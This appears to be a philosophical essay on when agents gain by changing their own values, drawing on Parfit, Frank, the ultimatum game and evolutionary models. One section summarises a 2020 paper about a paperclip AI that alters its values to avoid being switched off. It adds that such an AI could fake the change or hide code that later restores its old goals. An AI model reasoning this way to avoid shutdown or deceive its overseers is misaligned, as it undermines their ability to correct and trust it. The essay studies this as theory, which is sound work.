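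Yudkowsky would side with the old values, because on his view people may change how they reason in order to win, but not what counts as winning. He objected that "the utility function is not up for grabs" when discussing an argument that people must put an upper limit on their utilities to avoid exploitation. He compared changing it to deciding to prefer $1,000 to $1,000,000 so that taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem would no longer look like a mistake.

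If each set of values gets some weight, as with λ in the violinist example, people can still disagree about the weight. An outside measure such as happiness would give definite answers, though some might be unwelcome. Taking Charlie's cure for depression would count as rational, but so might taking Gandhi's murder pill if it left him cheerful. Gandhi could also ask why he should care about the measure. If he already cared about it, it would be part of his old values rather than an outside measure.

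The doubt raised in the reply looks reasonable when judged by a person's old values, because most changes would lead them to pursue things they do not now want. But the woman who took the pill did well by her old values, and people can change their values with similar results in less fanciful ways.

### The robbery and the emotions

A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. Opening it may not save them, since the robber might kill the whole family to avoid being caught. The man has a drug that will briefly make him thoroughly irrational, and he takes it while the robber watches. He then begs the robber to kill his children because he loves them. Threats no longer work on him, and he is in no state to call the police, so the robber has little reason to stay or to kill anyone.

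This example appears in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, where he calls it Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery. The name refers to the economist Thomas Schelling, who explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how people can gain by limiting their own freedom to choose. Parfit thought that, on any plausible theory, it would be rational for the man to take the drug. What the man does under its influence is still irrational, so Parfit called this a case of "rational irrationality".

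The drug takes away the man's reason instead of giving him stable new values. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that ordinary emotions can have a similar effect in sane people. In one of his examples, a man owns a $200 briefcase and would lose $300 in earnings if he went to court over its theft. If a thief knows that the man cares only about money, the thief can safely take it. If the man is visibly someone who would be furious and go to court anyway, the thief will probably leave it alone, and the man will keep the briefcase without losing any earnings.

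Guilt can help in the same way, by making a person a more attractive business partner. But this works only if other people can see the emotion and it is hard to fake. Frank pointed to signs people cannot fully control, such as blushing. In a 1993 experiment, he and two colleagues found that after talking for half an hour, students could predict somewhat better than chance whether a partner would cheat them.

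### An ultimatum game

The ultimatum game shows how accurately others must judge a person's values for her to benefit from changing them. A proposer offers a responder a whole number of units from a pot of 10 units of money. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps the rest. If she refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who wants only money will accept 1 unit, so a proposer who wants only money will offer 1.

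Now suppose the responder comes to value refusing any offer under 4 more than she values the money. If the proposer sees this, he offers 4 and keeps 6. If he doesn't, he offers 1 and she refuses. Let *p* be the chance that he sees it.

| Responder | Proposer sees her values | Proposer does not see them | Expected money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Refuses offers under 4 | 4 | 0 | 4*p* |

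The change gains her money, which is what she used to want, on average if 4*p* is more than 1, meaning that more than one proposer in four can tell what she is like.

The responder might do better by only pretending to be offended. She then gets 4 if the proposer believes her and can still accept 1 if he doesn't. If she convinces him with probability *f*, she expects 4*f* + (1 − *f*) = 1 + 3*f*. Suppose sincere indignation shows 80 per cent of the time, so that a responder who feels it expects 3.2. Pretending is then better if it works more than about 73 per cent of the time, and Frank's argument requires it to work less often than that.

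The calculation also changes once such responders are common. A proposer who can't read the responder is sure to get 6 if he offers 4. If he offers 1, he gets 9 from ordinary responders and nothing from the others, so offering 4 is better when more than a third of responders would refuse 1 (9 × 2/3 = 6). A responder who would refuse then gets 4 whether or not the proposer can read her, while an ordinary one gets 4 only when he can't. Any chance of being read now favours the responder who would refuse, so her disposition is easier to maintain than to introduce.

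Many people behave like the changed responder. In experiments since 1982, responders have often refused offers below about a fifth of the money, even from anonymous strangers who could not have known what they were like. Refusing cost them money, which suggests that many people care about unfair treatment for its own sake. The refusals don't show that anyone adopted this value to win.

Evolution could have produced such a preference without anybody choosing it. In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed studying preferences by assuming that people act on what they want, while material payoffs determine which kinds of people have more descendants. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya analysed a general model of this kind in 2007, for games in which both players have the same options. When players could see each other's preferences, an outcome could be stable only if it gave people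 the highest payoff they can get when everyone behaves alike. When they couldn't, an outcome could be stable only if nobody could get a higher material payoff by acting differently. Visibility matters in their model for much the same reason as in the ultimatum game.

Winning requires a fixed measure of success. These models use reproduction or money, but a person may want neither. A disposition that leads people to have more descendants wins by the reproductive measure even if it makes them miserable.

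### Changing values to be trusted

An agent that could rewrite its own values would not need to wait for evolution to change them. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an AI that wants only paperclips and whose programmers have become afraid of it. Suppose it would make 1,000 paperclips if left running, but there is an 80 per cent chance that the programmers will switch it off before it makes any. Its expected output is therefore 200. If it gave the programmers' wishes the same weight as paperclips, they would let it run and it might make 500, so by its old utility function it should make the change.

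If the AI kept its old function, it couldn't credibly promise to behave as the new one would require. The programmers know that once the AI no longer had to fear them, its old function would favour breaking the promise. Actually changing the function removes that incentive. Miller and colleagues think that such changes will usually meet three conditions: the agent expects to do better by its old function, it cares how others will treat it, and those others can at least partly observe its values.

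Bargaining gives agents another motive to change their values. Suppose two agents have to divide $100 and get nothing if they can't agree. An agent that would hate to get less than $80 will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent, but two such agents will get nothing from each other. Let *s* be the share of opponents who demand $80, and suppose that ordinary agents split the money equally with each other. The demanding agent averages 80(1 − *s*), and an ordinary one averages 50(1 − *s*) + 20*s*. The demanding agent does better until *s* reaches 60 per cent, when both average $32. Each agent that changed its values was right to expect a gain, but together these changes lowered the average from $50 to $32.

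A completely honest agent can also lose. In another of their examples, an agent defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave the castle alone if they know it is strong, destroy it if they know it is weak, and only raid the fields if they are unsure. An agent that cannot lie will announce that its castle is strong whenever it is, so attackers can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. If the three outcomes are worth 10, 0 and 7 to the agent, the honest agent averages 5. Attackers learn nothing from a known liar, so they always raid the fields and the liar gets 7.

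Being able to change one's values also makes it harder to earn trust. An agent that has cheated someone could repair its reputation by becoming honest, so it has less to lose by cheating. It would gain even more by faking the change, or by hiding a program that later restores its old values. Its partners would look for such tricks, and so would the agent itself after a real change, because it would not want its old values back.

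A series of value changes can also end in defeat by an agent's original values, even if each change wins by the values it holds at the time. Miller and colleagues imagine that the paperclip AI allies itself with one that wants thumbtacks, and that each comes to value both equally. They then meet a stronger AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its values. By their shared values, the extra thumbtacks from peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The paperclip AI now hates paperclips, the only thing it originally wanted. It could have protected itself by including in the first change a commitment to refuse any later change that would be worse by its original values, but its ally might then have trusted it less.

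If AIs compete so intensely that the slightest disadvantage is fatal, each might sacrifice a little more of its original goal to become a better ally or a more frightening enemy. The survivors could end up caring about almost nothing except influencing one another. Miller and colleagues present this as a possibility that depends on strong assumptions, including that the AIs fail to agree on a limit.

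### Learning to enjoy the means

The would-be diplomat who finds policy papers boring can gain from learning to love the subject, even if nobody else notices the change. Suppose becoming a diplomat is worth 100 to her, and the few papers she can force herself to read give her a 20 per cent chance. If she loved the subject, she would read far more and her chance would rise to 50 per cent, but the reading would take up evenings that she now values at 10. By her present values, the change is worth 50 − 10 = 40, while staying as she is would be worth 20.

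The diplomatic service might stop testing what candidates know about policy. Her chance would then be 20 per cent however much she read, but she would keep reading because she now enjoys it, and her total would be 20 − 10 = 10. If *r* is the probability of this, her total after the change is 40 − 30*r* on average, so the change is a good bet as long as *r* is below 2/3.

Parfit gives a similar example of a novelist, Kate. She believes that only happiness makes her life go well, but her strongest desire is for her books to be as good as possible. She sometimes works until she is exhausted and depressed, which is irrational by her own theory. But if she cared less about the books, her work would bore her and she would be less happy overall, so it is better for her happiness that she cares more about the books than about being happy.

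### How these changes escape the theorem

The theorem that ideal agents keep to their original values assumes modification independence, meaning that the environment responds to an agent's actions but not to its values. But robbers, proposers and business partners respond to an agent's values whenever they can detect them. This is why the responder with changed values gets 4 before she has refused anything, and why the programmers leave the AI running.

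The diplomat's case does not depend on anyone detecting her values. The theorem does not apply to it because her new enthusiasm makes up for a weakness that an ideal agent would not have.

### When the new values cost something

Like the AI that came to value revenge, the responder no longer just follows her old utility function after she changes. If the proposer doesn't notice the change and offers her 1, she refuses, which leaves her worse off by her old values. Her new values have to govern her choices even then, because a proposer who expected her to give in would never offer 4.

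Parfit and the philosopher David Gauthier disagreed about whether it is rational to act on a disposition in such a case. Gauthier argued that if a disposition is good for you to have, it is rational to act on it. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) replied with a story about two people on a desert island. One regularly threatens to set off a bomb in order to enslave the other, who protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Parfit thought the second would be mad to die for a coconut, even if ignoring threats had once saved his life. By then, Gauthier had retreated to the view that people need not stick to a disposition once they know it has failed to make their lives go better.

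Parfit seems right about the islander, who still wants to live. But if the responder's values have really changed, she now wants to refuse unfair offers more than she wants the money, so refusing is the best way to get what she wants. She has done nothing irrational by her present values, and she has lost only if the outcome is measured in money.

The reply's doubt therefore seems right about changes that happen to people, since nothing ensures that a bereavement or a new job will serve what they wanted before, but it is wrong about changes that people choose because they correctly predict that the change will serve their present values. Opportunities to make such changes may be uncommon, because they require either other people who can tell what one's values are or a personal weakness that a new value would correct.

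Even Gandhi's pill could be one of them. Suppose a dictator will massacre a village unless he believes Gandhi has become willing to kill him, and Gandhi could convince him by taking the pill in public. If Gandhi cared only about how many people die, he should take it, provided he would probably kill fewer people afterwards than he had saved. If he also cares about not being a killer, he has to weigh that against the villagers' lives.
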